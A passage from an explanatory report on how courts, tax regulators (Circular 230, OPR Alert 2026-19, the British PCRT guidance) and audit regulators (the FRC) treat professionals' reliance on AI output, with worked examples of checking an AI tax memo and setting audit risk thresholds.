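Software that does consult a database is much more useful, and may well do parts of the first two checks better than a tired person. Looking up a citation and comparing a quotation with the published text, letter by letter, are mechanical tasks that don't need a language model. A citator does a good part of the fourth check. Such programs can establish that a case with a given name and number is in the database, that the quoted words appear on the cited page, or that no listed decision has overruled the case.

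Automated checks cannot firmly establish that a cited case supports the argument. That depends on what the court had to decide and which facts mattered to it, and a program needs a language model to judge this. That model is as prone to error as the one that wrote the draft, and the two may misread a decision in the same way, particularly if they learned from similar text. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the best AI checker caught 95% of altered quotations but 84% of errors overall. Even at the 95% rate, if misses were independent, there would be about a 14% chance of missing at least one false quotation in a brief with three, like Howe's.

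In TheNigeriaLawyer's *Fake Citations*, Sir Colin Birss, the judge who chaired the Civil Justice Council's working group on AI, accepts that a lawyer may use AI to summarise documents, but only after reading them. He calls it "crazy" to rely on the summary without doing so. His rule is right for the few decisions a brief relies on, but it seems too strict for a first pass through hundreds of search results, where a summary only helps a lawyer decide what to read.

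For now, it is sensible for lawyers to run checking software and still read the cited cases, just as carefully when the software finds no errors. One could fairly object that if software comes to catch more errors than people do, requiring lawyers to read the cases may add work without adding accuracy. But litigators also read cases to prepare for a judge who may ask at the hearing how the facts differ from the client's, and for an opponent who will look for passages that hurt the client's position. Cheap checkers may also raise the standard expected of lawyers, since a court could reasonably ask why a lawyer did not spend two minutes running one.

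### Disclosure rules and filing certificates

Some courts have added their own requirements. A disclosure rule requires filers to reveal that they used AI. A filing certificate is a signed statement about AI use or citation checking, and some judges require both. The table compares five examples.

| Court | What the filer discloses about AI | What the filer certifies about the content |
|---|---|---|
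| Federal court, Northern District of Texas | Its use in a brief, on the first page; the specific parts if the judge directs | Nothing beyond Rule 11 |
| Judge Arteaga, federal court, Eastern District of Pennsylvania | The tool, how the filer used it and which portions it generated | Every citation to the law or the record is verified as accurate |
| New York state courts, under the optional model rule | Nothing | The filer has reviewed the paper, and it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material |
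| Florida state courts | Nothing | The legal authorities exist and are accurately cited |
| Supreme Court of New South Wales, for written submissions | Nothing separate, but the duty to verify applies only where the author used AI | The authorities exist, are accurate and are relevant |

Other courts take positions in between. Singapore's courts do not require disclosure at filing but may ask a filer to declare compliance with their guidance on AI. The Federal Court of Canada requires a declaration for AI-generated content but exempts tools that only suggest changes to a person's own text.

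Several of Florida's judicial circuits had ordered filers to disclose their use of AI and certify the accuracy of their papers. The Eighteenth Circuit issued its order in February 2026, explaining in part that judges should not have to search through citations to find out whether cases exist. In May, the Supreme Court of Florida called such orders reasonable but barred local courts from imposing them (*In re: Representations by Signers of Filings*, 2026). An amended statewide rule replaced the local orders in June, and the Eighteenth Circuit rescinded its own.

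The Florida wording is stricter than Rule 11 in one respect. A signer represents that there are good grounds for the paper "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief", but the new clause about authorities has no such qualification. Read literally, the clause makes the signer's representation false whenever a cited case does not exist, however carefully the signer checked. But judges have discretion over sanctions and must give the signer notice and a chance to be heard before imposing one, so a careful lawyer misled by a contaminated database would probably not be sanctioned.

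In another respect, the wording may be too narrow. Howe's authorities all existed, and a lawyer in his position could argue that "accurately cited" refers only to names and numbers. A court would probably reject that argument for an invented quotation, but it is less certain to do so for a misstated holding. New York's ban on fabricated "material" has the same weakness. The relevance requirement in New South Wales goes a little further, and Rule 11 already covers any legal contention without a basis. A lawyer who complies with a rule about verified citations therefore still has to do the third, fourth and fifth checks.

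Bloomberg Law's *NY Court System Proposes Permissive AI Policy for Attorneys* (2026) reported that New York's policy came from the court system's advisory committee on AI, which preferred a certificate implied by the signature to a ban or a disclosure rule. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) put the policy into effect in June. Under the order, courts should not require filers to disclose AI use, because their duties apply whether or not they used it. Judges may still adopt their own rules, but the order encourages those who want one to use the model rule.

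### Whether the extra rules are worth having

Paykin (2026), in *Is This AI Rule Necessary?*, argues that a disclosure requirement is hard to define and adds little to lawyers' existing duties. The paper opposes a bill pending in New York that would require a separate affidavit with any filing drafted with the assistance of generative AI. The bill defines generative AI so broadly that the term would cover grammar suggestions in Microsoft Word, Google Translate and the software that makes a scanned exhibit searchable. If nearly every filing carried a disclosure, a judge would learn almost nothing from them. Detailed disclosures might also reveal a lawyer's strategy, which the law normally protects. The bill also has no penalty for omitting the affidavit, so the most careless lawyers could ignore the requirement at little risk.

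Paykin also points out that courts have punished false citations under ordinary rules since *Mata*. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit considered requiring a certificate but decided against it after lawyers objected, and the court warned that "I used AI" would not excuse an otherwise sanctionable offence. Paykin reports that about 16% of federal trial and magistrate judges had a standing order on AI by February 2024, and that most of those judges have since withdrawn or narrowed their orders or let them lapse. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025) instead describes a trend towards mandatory transparency among New York judges. Both accounts may be accurate, since courts have been moving in different directions.

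Supporters of certificates can answer that a court's power to punish false citations does not necessarily prevent them. Paykin cites a worldwide database that had logged over 1,394 cases of AI fabrications in court papers, though most of those courts already required lawyers to check their filings. A certificate makes the lawyer take a specific step when filing, and a false certificate is easier to prove than an inadequate inquiry. Disclosure can also help a busy judge decide which papers to look at first. These benefits are plausible, but a lawyer who does not open the cited cases may sign a certificate just as carelessly. Comparing false citations in courts with and without certificates would help settle the matter, but Paykin does not provide such a comparison.

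On the arguments so far, a short certificate about the content looks better than disclosure of the tool. It does not depend on a definition of AI, it will not go out of date when AI is in every word processor, and it covers a false citation copied from an old brief as well as one from a chatbot. The Civil Justice Council's consultation paper adds that making lawyers name their tools might suggest that responsibility had moved from the lawyer to the product.

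The council reached a similar position on lawyers' own documents. Its working group consulted in February 2026, and most respondents thought existing duties were sufficient for pleadings and skeleton arguments, according to Weightmans' *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents* (2026). The final report, published in October, makes 15 recommendations. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* says the report rejects both a general declaration by lawyers and a general duty to identify their tools. The report calls instead for a practice direction (detailed court rules) to gather the existing duties and sanctions in one place. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee would have to draft it, so the recommendations do not yet bind anyone.

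The recommendations treat evidence differently. Witnesses of fact would have to declare that AI had not "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). Experts could use AI for substance but would have to explain how in enough detail for the other side to test it. The consultation paper cites a 2025 survey of 525 expert witnesses, 20% of whom had used AI in that role. Treating evidence differently makes sense because a judge can check a cited case, whatever tool found it, but cannot check what a witness would have written unaided. If a model made an uncertain memory sound confident, the finished statement may contain no trace of the change.

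The argument from existing duties is weakest for people without lawyers. They have no professional regulator and often cannot afford a legal database. They also account for most AI-tainted filings in US courts, according to the database that Paykin cites. Florida's new rule applies to them as well as to lawyers. In England, the council's working group had no mandate to cover them, but so many respondents raised the problem that it recommended urgent work on guidance.

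## Preparing tax returns and tax advice

In litigation, an opponent usually looks up the cases cited in a brief. Nobody routinely checks the cases behind a tax return, which normally cites none, and the IRS examines only a small share of returns. A deduction that rests on an invented decision may therefore never be noticed. When practitioners give written advice, Circular 230 forbids them to take into account the chance that the IRS will not audit the return.

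### Who Circular 230 binds

Circular 230 binds lawyers, certified public accountants, enrolled agents (tax specialists licensed by the IRS) and a few smaller groups when they practise before the IRS. Practice includes corresponding with the agency, representing a client in an audit and giving written advice about a transaction. A federal appeals court held in *Loving v. IRS* (2014) that preparing returns for pay is not in itself practice. Someone with no licence can therefore use a chatbot to fill in returns and owe no duties under the circular, although the statutory penalties for preparers still apply. The IRS's Office of Professional Responsibility (OPR), which enforces the circular, issued an alert on the boundary between preparing returns and practice, *Drawing the Line*, in February 2026.

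Licensed practitioners cannot use the same gap, at least on the circular's wording, because sections 10.22 and 10.34 both expressly mention tax returns. Congress may also narrow the gap. The Senate has unanimously passed the Taxpayer Assistance and Service Act, which would expand IRS oversight of paid preparers, according to The Tax Adviser. The bill has gone to the House.

### Positions, facts and competence

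Section 10.22 requires practitioners to be diligent when they prepare, approve and file returns and other IRS papers, and when they determine whether their statements to the Treasury or to a client are correct. This duty applies equally to text they write themselves and text they paste from a chatbot.

Section 10.34 applies to the position taken on the return, regardless of the argument behind it. A practitioner may not recklessly sign a return containing a position that lacks a reasonable basis, or one that the rules on preparer penalties treat as unreasonable. In practice, an ordinary position needs "substantial authority" unless the return specially discloses it. Practitioners often take substantial authority to mean roughly a 40% chance of success, and a reasonable basis to mean 20%, though the regulations give no numbers. Statutes, regulations and court decisions count as authority.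 A tax professional's opinion does not, although the authorities it relies on may, and a language model's analysis can hardly rank higher than that opinion. An invented case adds no support to a position, but the position may still be sound if real authorities support it.

Section 10.34 also allows a practitioner to rely in good faith on information from the client without verifying it. The practitioner may not ignore what the information implies, and must ask questions if it looks wrong, incomplete or inconsistent with another fact. If a language model extracts a figure from the client's contract, the figure is the model's output and may differ from the contract, so the allowance for client information does not clearly cover it. Models also make it easy to accept 400 pages from a client and read only a two-page summary. A practitioner who then misses a contradiction on page 212 cannot say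 that the client withheld it, because the client supplied the full document.

Section 10.35 requires the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that the matter calls for. A practitioner who lacks the knowledge may acquire it by studying the law or consulting an expert. A model can help with the studying, but someone who knows only what the model wrote cannot tell whether it was right. The 2026 Accounting Today column *AI, due diligence and the new IRS* calls this the competence illusion and adds, "A junior associate's errors look like errors. AI errors look like expertise." This seems to overstate how easy it is to spot a junior associate's errors, but a model's fluent writing does lack the hesitant or clumsy wording that often helps a reviewer see where to look harder.

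Section 10.37 requires practitioners who give written advice to base it on reasonable assumptions about fact and law, consider the relevant facts they know or should know, and apply the law to those facts. The IRS judges the advice by what a reasonable practitioner would have done, considering the scope of the engagement and how specific the client's question was. A memo can fail this test even when its conclusion is right, for example if the deduction is allowable but the only case cited for it does not exist.

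### Whether a language model is "another person"

The presumption of diligence in section 10.22(b) for practitioners who rely on "the work product of another person" could matter most to a firm using AI. It took effect in June 2014, according to FindLaw's *Diligence as to accuracy*, and applies only if the practitioner used reasonable care in engaging, supervising, training and evaluating that person. A partner with a well-trained, well-supervised associate can therefore benefit from it even if the partner misses one of the associate's errors. If the presumption covered language models, a firm that had tested its tool thoroughly could argue that it did not need to check every answer.

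The wording is against this. Circular 230 does not define "person", and the tax code's own definition covers individuals, trusts, estates, partnerships, companies and similar bodies, but not software. The firm's best textual argument is that the person is the company selling the tool and the memo is that company's work product. The presumption also takes account of "the nature of the relationship", which helps the firm because nobody expects a practitioner to train an outside specialist. But nobody at the software company has looked at the machine-tool maker's settlement or formed a view on it. The argument would be much stronger for a service whose own tax staff review each memo before sending it.

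The purpose of the rule supports the same conclusion, though less decisively. The tax practitioner Pramod Kumar Siva argues in Bloomberg Government's *Don’t Trust AI, Always Verify. Tax Law Still Needs Humans* (2026) that people prompt AI but do not supervise it, that it does not learn from correction as an associate does, and that it owes no loyalty. Siva therefore treats it as an instrument, like a calculator, but one that needs closer watching because its failures look plausible. Siva also says that AI does not reason, but the argument does not depend on that claim. An associate who is unsure can ask, and a careless one may lose a job or a licence, so a partner has good reasons to trust an associate's work without checking every line.

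The *Accounting Today* column takes the opposite approach and applies the four verbs to the tool. "Engaging" means assessing the tool's sources before the firm adopts it. "Supervising" means requiring the tool to label which statements come from verified primary law. "Training" means confirming that it checks citations against official texts, and "evaluating" means seeing whether it ranks a statute above a commentator. These are sensible checks for a buyer, but all four are ways of evaluating a product. The column also treats the four steps as conditions for any reliance on another's work, whereas under the regulation they give rise to a presumption.

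The benefits of careful testing are a reason for Treasury to consider a separate rule for tested AI tools, but not a reason to read "person" as including them. One could argue that the presumption should cover these tools because it exists to reward care that prevents errors, and careful testing prevents errors too. If a tool made fewer mistakes than associates do, refusing it the presumption might look like a preference for people as such. But an associate's mistake usually affects one memo, while, as Siva points out, an AI system can produce thousands of wrong tax positions almost at once. A firm's tests may also miss a fault that appears only in unusual cases.

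If section 10.22(b) does not cover AI models, a practitioner who relies on one loses the presumption of diligence but is still held only to the ordinary duty of diligence in section 10.22(a). Someone who read the cases, traced the facts and redid the calculations has met that duty without the presumption. Siva wants Treasury to exclude models expressly and thinks this would create strict liability for submitting invented authority. That does not follow, because a diligent practitioner would not have violated the duty, and the IRS would still have to prove that any violation of section 10.22 was wilful. Siva also proposes that relying on AI without human verification should itself violate the duty, which fits the existing rule much better.

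The presumption can also apply when a partner relies on a memo by an associate who used AI, because the partner is relying on a person. The partner must have taken reasonable care in training and supervising the associate, which now includes the associate's use of the tool. However, sections 10.34 and 10.37 expressly modify the presumption, so it cannot excuse an unreasonable return position or unreasonable reliance in written advice. For a memo supporting a deduction, those sections will usually matter more than the presumption.

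### Alert 2026-19

OPR issued its guidance on generative AI, *Introductory Guidelines for Responsible AI Use in Federal Tax Practice*, as Alert 2026-19 on 24 June 2026. The text that Bramwell reprints quotes section 10.22(a) but does not mention 10.22(b), so OPR has not settled the "another person" question. OPR does tell practitioners that they cannot rely solely on AI, which leaves little room for a presumption in practice. A 2024 OPR presentation, quoted in AI Lab Library's *Lesson 8*, similarly required due diligence "in assessing the reliability of AI-created results".

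The alert's main instruction is to review all AI-created documents, and any AI-written language in other documents, even a single pasted paragraph, before they go to a client or the IRS. Practitioners who give written advice must verify facts, citations and calculations, read the cases, confirm the inputs and formulas behind any forecast, and treat the AI draft as a starting point.

Even a commentary on the alert misdescribes it slightly. *Professional Responsibility in the Age of Generative AI*, published by Current Federal Tax Developments, reports OPR as observing that courts increasingly penalise "legal and tax professionals". OPR wrote this about lawyers, and described cases against other tax professionals as "slowly emerging". The commentary carries a note that Google's NotebookLM assisted in its preparation, but it is impossible to tell whether the software or the human author introduced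 the difference, and a reader would discover it only by opening the alert.

OPR also warns that reliance on a system may be unreasonable under section 10.37 if its logic is opaque. This warning is more workable if "opaque" means that the practitioner cannot trace each statement to a law, a case or a document, and each figure to its inputs and formula. A strict reading would cast doubt on reliance on every large language model, because nobody, including the developer, can fully trace how a model arrived at a particular sentence. The alert supports the more workable reading, because in it OPR objects to blind reliance especially where "the underlying logic or sources are unclear". CPA Practice Advisor's *Opacity, Not Billing, Is the Real AI Risk Under Circular 230* (2026) also stresses that most general-purpose systems do not reliably show which statute, regulation or decision an answer rests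 on.

On that reading, the model's opacity matters much less once the practitioner has found and read the authorities, because the advice is then based on those authorities. Asking the model to explain its answer is no substitute for reading them, since the model generates the explanation in the same way as the answer.

The alert is weaker on the technology. It interprets section 10.35 as requiring practitioners to understand an AI system's "operational mechanics, limitations, and risks", which sounds more demanding than the reasonable understanding that the American Bar Association expects of lawyers. Yet it describes generative AI as a program that continually evolves and learns from itself, whereas a language model in ordinary use does not normally change until its developer updates it. A practitioner who believed this description might expect a tool to stop making an error once corrected,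 when the tool may well make the same error for the next client.

### How settled the American rules are

The alert interprets Circular 230 and does not amend it. *OPR Guidance on Use of AI in Tax Practice* (Stromsem, 2026) calls the alert broad and general, partly because the technology keeps changing. The alert's passage on fees was the most disputed, because it told practitioners to pass on the savings from AI. Mark Koziel, head of the AICPA, replied that the language was not authoritative and might be "overstepping a little bit", according to The Tax Adviser's *AICPA seeks IRS clarity on AI guidelines, CPA fees*. The Tax Adviser also reported that in November OPR's director promised further guidance on AI and fees, and said the office had not meant that practitioners must cut fees simply because AI makes them more efficient. The duty to verify, which follows more directly from the text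 of the regulations, does not seem to have caused a similar dispute.

The IRS Advisory Council, a group of outside advisers to the agency, also addressed AI use by return preparers in its report of 18 November 2026. The report covers 33 issues, including professional responsibility and the confidentiality of taxpayer information, according to Newsroom America's *IRS Advisory Council Issues Annual Report With 33 Recommendations* (2026).

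In December 2024, the Treasury Department's *Regulations Governing Practice Before the Internal Revenue Service* (2024) proposed wide changes to Circular 230. One would expand the competence requirement to include technological competency related to tax practice, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *IRS Proposes Changes to Circular 230* (2024). The changes were still proposals when the *Accounting Today* column appeared in mid-2026. Western CPE, a training company, wrote after the June alert that Circular 230 had not changed, and no final rule appears to have followed.

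A practitioner might argue that Treasury would not need to add technological competence if section 10.35 already required it. This argument has some force against the alert's demand that practitioners understand how a system works, but much less against the demand that they check its output, because section 10.35 already requires thoroughness and section 10.22 already requires practitioners to determine whether their statements are correct.

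### The British guidance

The main British tax bodies published guidance on AI on 19 January 2026, five months before the alert. Tax advisers in Britain do not have to join a professional body, but seven bodies, including the Chartered Institute of Taxation and the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), share a code called *Professional Conduct in Relation to Taxation* (PCRT). Compliance is mandatory for members who do tax work (Cattell, 2026, *Professional bodies publish guidance on using AI for tax work*). A revised version of the code took effect on 1 January 2026.

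ICAEW's *Professional Conduct in Relation to Taxation bodies publish guidance on using AI* (2026) describes guidance that identifies the ethical risks of AI, with possible safeguards, under each fundamental principle of the Professional Conduct in Relation to Taxation (PCRT) code. These principles include integrity, confidentiality, and professional competence and due care. ACCA's *New PCRT guidance issued* says that AI output is not authoritative tax or legal advice on its own, so members need safeguards against unchecked use. The same principles apply whether or not a member used AI.

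American and British practitioners would probably check a memo in much the same way. But the British code works from principles, so whether a model counts as a person matters much less. The British approach also leaves more to the member's judgment, whereas the American alert calls for thorough review of everything the AI wrote. If a member faces a complaint, the Taxation Disciplinary Board applies the version of the code in force at the time of the incident, according to *Updated PCRT and new AI Topical Guidance* in the British magazine *Tax Adviser*. Advisers outside the seven bodies cannot ignore the code entirely, because HM Revenue and Customs reflects it in its own standard for tax agents, as *AI ethics and compliance*, an article from the software company Sage, notes.

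### Checking a memo that supports a deduction

The machine-tool maker's memo shows how the American provisions work together. Suppose the company paid a neighbouring business $610,000 to settle two disputes. It paid $160,000 as compensation for machines delivered late and $450,000 to settle the neighbour's claim to own part of the land under the factory. The AI draft treats the whole sum as a business expense and cites a Tax Court decision in support.

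Before uploading anything, the firm has to confirm that the tool is secure enough for client data, because unauthorised disclosure of tax return information can be a crime. Siva also warns that a client's documents may lose the legal privilege that would otherwise keep them confidential if the firm puts them into a public chatbot. The partner can then check the draft's claims one at a time.

| Claim in the draft | What to check it against | Main provisions | Result |
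|---|---|---|---|
| The company paid $610,000 during the tax year | Bank record, ledger, settlement agreement | 10.22, 10.34 | Correct |
| The whole payment settled ordinary business claims | The agreement's division of the money; the neighbour's original complaint | 10.34, 10.37 | Wrong: $450,000 concerned title to land |
| A Tax Court decision allows the deduction | The court's own records and a legal database | 10.22, 10.37 | No such decision |
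| The law allows the full deduction | The tax code, the regulations and real cases | 10.34, 10.35, 10.37 | Only for the $160,000 |
| The deduction saves $128,100 in tax | A fresh calculation at 21% | 10.22 | $33,600 |

The payment date matters because a business can generally deduct this kind of settlement only in the year it pays. The partner may take the client's word for many facts, but the agreement contradicts the claim that the whole sum was a business expense, so section 10.34 requires the partner to ask the client about it. The neighbour's original complaint is also worth reading, because the two sides may have divided the money in the agreement with tax in mind, and the IRS need not accept a division that does not match the real dispute.

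Deleting the invented decision would not fix the memo. In *United States v. Gilmore* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court looked to the origin of the claim to decide whether legal costs were a business expense. Treasury regulations treat the cost of defending title to property as part of the cost of the property, so the company adds the $450,000 to the cost of its land and cannot deduct it now. The draft had no authority for deducting that amount. The late-delivery payment is an ordinary business expense, so the $160,000 deduction is sound, but the draft cited the wrong authority for it.

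Competence under section 10.35 matters most here. A partner who knows this area will ask about the land on first seeing the agreement, but one who doesn't will have to research the question separately because the draft left the rule out. The partner also has to confirm that each authority is still in force. *Accounting Today* gives the example of a 2024 Treasury regulation on reporting by cryptocurrency brokers, which Congress cancelled in April 2025. A tool that quoted the regulation accurately could still misstate current law.

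The alert tells practitioners to document both their use of AI and their checks. For this memo, the file should contain:

- the name and version of the tool, the date, the instructions and the unedited draft;
- the settlement agreement, the complaint and the bank record, with the relevant passages marked;
- the question to the client about the land, and the answer;
- a copy of each authority, with the passage relied on and the date someone confirmed that it was still in force;
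- the search that failed to find the Tax Court decision;
- the new calculation, the reasons for reducing the deduction to $160,000, and the name of whoever checked each item.

The partner will already have much of this material after checking, so keeping it adds little work. A note saying only "AI output reviewed" would be nearly worthless, because a partner who only skimmed the original memo could have signed it too. If the IRS later questions the partner's diligence, the marked agreement and the failed search are direct evidence of what the partner did and do not depend on any presumption about "another person".

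## Using AI output in an audit

Unlike a tax partner reviewing a memo or a litigator reviewing the citations in a brief, an auditor cannot check every item, because a company's accounts may summarise millions of transactions. Auditors have therefore always relied on incomplete checks, and their regulators allow AI tools a margin of error that courts do not allow in a list of citations.

### What an audit promises

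An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's financial statements as a whole are free from material misstatement, meaning an error or omission serious enough to influence the people who use them. The opinion offers reasonable assurance, a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. Even if every invoice an auditor samples is correct, some of the others may be wrong. The profession accepts this as long as the chance of missing a material misstatement is low enough.

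An audit opinion can be correct even if the accounts contain hundreds of small errors, whereas a single invented case makes a court paper defective. An auditor can therefore use a tool that misses one risky contract in ten, provided the auditor knows roughly how often it misses them and the rest of the audit compensates for the misses.

This tolerance applies to how auditors find the items worth testing, not to fabricated evidence. If a model makes up an invoice and the auditor files it as proof of a sale, the auditor has no more excuse than a lawyer who cites a fabricated authority.

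The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) applied this reasoning to language models in March 2026, in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) for the central technical teams that build AI tools and write audit methods for their firms. The FRC argues that an AI procedure may reduce the risk of a wrong audit opinion by much more than the alternatives would, and that a firm may then accept a higher risk of faulty output from the tool if the audit as a whole is still safer. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes the guidance as the first of its kind from any audit regulator and adds that the human auditor is always accountable.

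Anyone quoting the FRC's guidance should use the PDF. An AI tool converted the PDF into the FRC's web version, and the FRC warns that no human has verified the conversion.

### Three ways an AI tool can harm an audit

The most familiar danger is what the FRC calls "deficient output". A language model may fabricate or omit information, distort meaning, reason badly or contradict itself. The user can also cause deficient output. In one of the FRC's examples, an auditor uploads last year's memo as background, and the tool gives weight to facts that are no longer true. In another, an auditor asks a tool to assess a company's internal controls one at a time and then combine the results. The auditor doesn't ask it to look for weaknesses that several controls share, so the overall assessment may be too favourable.

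In agentic systems, which carry out several steps towards a goal with some autonomy, a small error in one step can grow as later steps build on it. A system that repeatedly condenses its own instructions to save space can also drift from the auditor's original request.

Misuse of output occurs when an auditor misunderstands what a correct answer covers. Suppose a tool searches a set of contracts for leases and summarises the lease clauses correctly. An auditor who mistakes this for a summary of the entire contracts may miss a clause requiring the company to pay for cleaning up a site.

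The remaining danger is a non-compliant methodology, where the tool works and the staff follow the firm's manual, but the audit falls short of auditing standards because the manual is wrong. This could easily happen with tools that cover every transaction. An auditor learns a lot about a few dozen transactions from a traditional test, but may learn only a little about each of a million from an AI analysis. The FRC thinks it may be impossible to compare the two numerically, so the firm has to use judgment. If the firm overrates the AI analysis, it repeats the mistake in every audit that follows the manual.

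Buying a better model mostly helps with deficient output. In ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC’s guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), Daniel Clark, chair of the institute's technology faculty board, considers misuse particularly tricky. Staff have to learn both how to use the software and when to doubt a result that looks finished.

### Four safeguards and how they trade off

The FRC groups safeguards against deficient output into four types. A firm can often do less of one type if it does more of another.

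| Safeguard | What the firm does | What can justify doing less |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Splits the work into small steps, makes the model cite its sources, passes arithmetic to a calculator | An auditor will read the source documents anyway |
| Tool approval | Tests the tool on ordinary, unusual and deliberately difficult cases | An auditor will review the output thoroughly |
| Staff training and rules | Teaches staff when and how to use the tool, and may fix the wording of prompts | The tool leaves staff few choices to make |
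| Human review | Has a competent person check the output | The tool did consistently well in tests, and staff use it as trained |

Tool approval, which the FRC calls certification, is a more formal version of the steps that the AICPA's section 1.4 expects from a tax practitioner. UK quality management rules require an audit firm to have reasonable assurance that its staff follow professional standards, which is partly why firms test their tools. The FRC assumes that a firm approves a tool for a particular use, so approval to summarise board minutes does not cover reviewing contracts.

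The approval team looks at what goes into the tool, how its parts fit together and what comes out. It usually cannot inspect a language model's training data, because the developer may not share it. The FRC does not treat this as a reason to reject the model, but the firm may need to test the output more. Testing should include cases aimed at known faults, such as overconfidence, and a variety of other cases, because it is hard to predict where a language model will do badly. The firm may repeat the approval process after a significant update, a change of use, a run of errors or the passage of time. When a few audit teams try out a tool before full approval, they often also carry out the ordinary procedure in full.

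How far a firm can rely on its approval of an AI tool, rather than on review of each output, depends on how much freedom auditors have in using it. If a central team writes and tests the prompts, the test results are good evidence of how the tool will behave in an audit. Central testing is weaker evidence if auditors write their own prompts, because nobody has tested those, and a reviewer may have to check each output more closely.

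The safeguards can also weaken one another, since automation bias may make a reviewer less careful with a tool that has passed its tests. Clark was disappointed to find automation bias "buried in just a single paragraph", though the FRC also mentions it briefly in several other places. The FRC's most practical suggestion is that a reviewer might form an independent view, for example by listing the risks in the audit and comparing that list with the tool's. This probably works best if the reviewer writes the list before seeing the tool's.

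Smaller firms have fewer safeguards to choose from. Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics and tech, points out that they don't have the teams of specialists that the FRC has in mind and rely heavily on outside suppliers. Clark says that most AI tools now used in audits are features added to existing products, and would have liked advice on what to ask the vendors. Under the FRC's approach, a small firm that cannot test a tool properly can review more of the output instead, but that may use up most of the time the tool was supposed to save.

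### Board minutes and contracts

The FRC works through two imaginary uses of AI, and the safeguards come out very differently.

In the first example, a tool summarises a company's board minutes so that the auditor can spot signs of risk. The tool divides the minutes into numbered passages and summarises each meeting separately. It then looks for themes across the year and combines the results. Its instructions are to cite a passage for every statement and to include anything that might be relevant. The firm tests the tool on minutes from companies of different sizes and sectors but does not require perfect accuracy.

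The auditor must still read the minutes. The firm in the example considered a more complex system that might have made this unnecessary, but doubted that current models would be consistent enough. Because an auditor will read the source, the firm can approve the tool with a higher error rate than it would otherwise accept. Reading the minutes reduces the time the tool saves, but the summary may still help the auditor notice something they would have missed and decide which passages to reread.

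In the second example, the auditor will test a selection of a company's sales contracts to check whether it has recorded its revenue correctly. To help choose which contracts to test, the tool's model searches each contract for warning signs. Some are easy to spot, such as a refund clause or an unusually long term, while others need interpretation, such as whether the customer takes control of the goods gradually or all at once. A calculator turns the findings into a risk score, and the auditor tests every contract that scores above a set threshold.

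No human checks each classification the tool makes. The auditor considers whether the overall result fits what the audit team knows about the company, and can see which warning signs put a contract on the list. The tool is also supposed to refer uncertain classifications to the auditor, but this may be the weakest part of the design because language models guess so readily. The firm in the example tests the tool on some deliberately ambiguous contracts to see whether it refers them.

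The main reason to treat the two uses differently is that mistakes have different consequences. If the tool wrongly flags an ordinary contract, an auditor loses some time testing it, but if the tool misses a risky contract, the auditor may never open it. Without a review of each contract to catch such misses, the firm depends heavily on its approval tests to estimate how many there will be. The FRC calls performance in those tests a good proxy for performance in real audits. That is reasonable if the company's contracts resemble the ones in the tests, but much less reasonable if they are in another language or come from an unusual trade.

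### When extra tests are worth doing

With a lower score threshold, the auditor catches more higher-risk contracts but also has to test more ordinary ones. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, a company has 1,000 sales contracts, of which 50 are higher risk, and the audit firm can choose between two thresholds.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk contracts flagged | 45 | 48 |
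| Other contracts flagged | 38 | 95 |
| Contracts the auditor tests | 83 | 143 |
| Higher-risk contracts missed | 5 | 2 |

Even at the higher threshold, the tool does far better than chance. If the auditor picked 83 contracts at random, only about four would be higher risk. An experienced auditor choosing by judgment would find more, but would have to do very well to find 45. The FRC argues on this basis for tolerating an imperfect tool.

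At the lower threshold, the auditor performs 60 more tests and finds three more higher-risk contracts, or one for every 20 extra tests, compared with one for roughly every two tests at the higher threshold. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends mainly on how large a misstatement the missed contracts could cause. In this example, a misstatement of £500,000 would be material. The next table shows the largest misstatement that could remain in the missed contracts, under three assumptions about how large the error in a single contract could be.

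| Largest possible error in one contract | Five contracts missed | Two contracts missed |
|---|---|---|
| £80,000 | £400,000 | £160,000 |
| £150,000 | £750,000 | £300,000 |
| £300,000 | £1,500,000 | £600,000 |

If no contract could be wrong by more than £80,000, the missed contracts could not add up to a material misstatement at either threshold, so the auditor has little reason to do the 60 extra tests. If the largest possible error is £150,000, the extra tests bring the worst case from above the limit to below it, as they do for any figure between £100,000 and £250,000. At £300,000, they lower the worst case but leave it above the limit, so the auditor also needs another procedure, such as testing all the largest contracts whatever their score.

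This calculation is cautious, since most higher-risk contracts are probably recorded correctly. It also leaves out errors elsewhere in the accounts, which would use up part of the £500,000. The auditor may already have good evidence about revenue from other work, such as matching sales to cash received. The FRC's firm considers all of this when it sets its threshold. It starts from the assurance it needs about revenue and subtracts what its other procedures supply.

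In a real audit, the firm has only an estimate of the tool's detection rate from its approval tests. It doesn't know that there are 50 higher-risk contracts or that the tool missed five. If the tool found 45 of 50 risky contracts in those tests, its true detection rate could be between about 78% and 97%. At 78%, it would miss 11 of the company's 50, and the firm would weigh its choice of threshold quite differently.

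The auditor could instead spend the 60 tests on contracts picked at random from the 917 that the tool did not flag. This would be a poor way to find the five missed contracts, since it would turn up any of them less than a third of the time. But it could reveal a fault that nobody had thought to test for. If the tool had overlooked a group of 50 other risky contracts, say because they used unfamiliar wording, 60 random picks would have about a 97% chance of including at least one. Lowering the threshold might not catch any of them, because the tool would still not recognise the wording. Lowering the threshold seems the better use of the time if the tool is well tested, but random picks may be better if it is new.

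### The American rules

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the standards for audits of listed companies, subject to approval by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The PCAOB recently changed its rules on evidence and on firms' quality control. Both sets apply when an auditor uses a language model, though neither includes a method for testing one.

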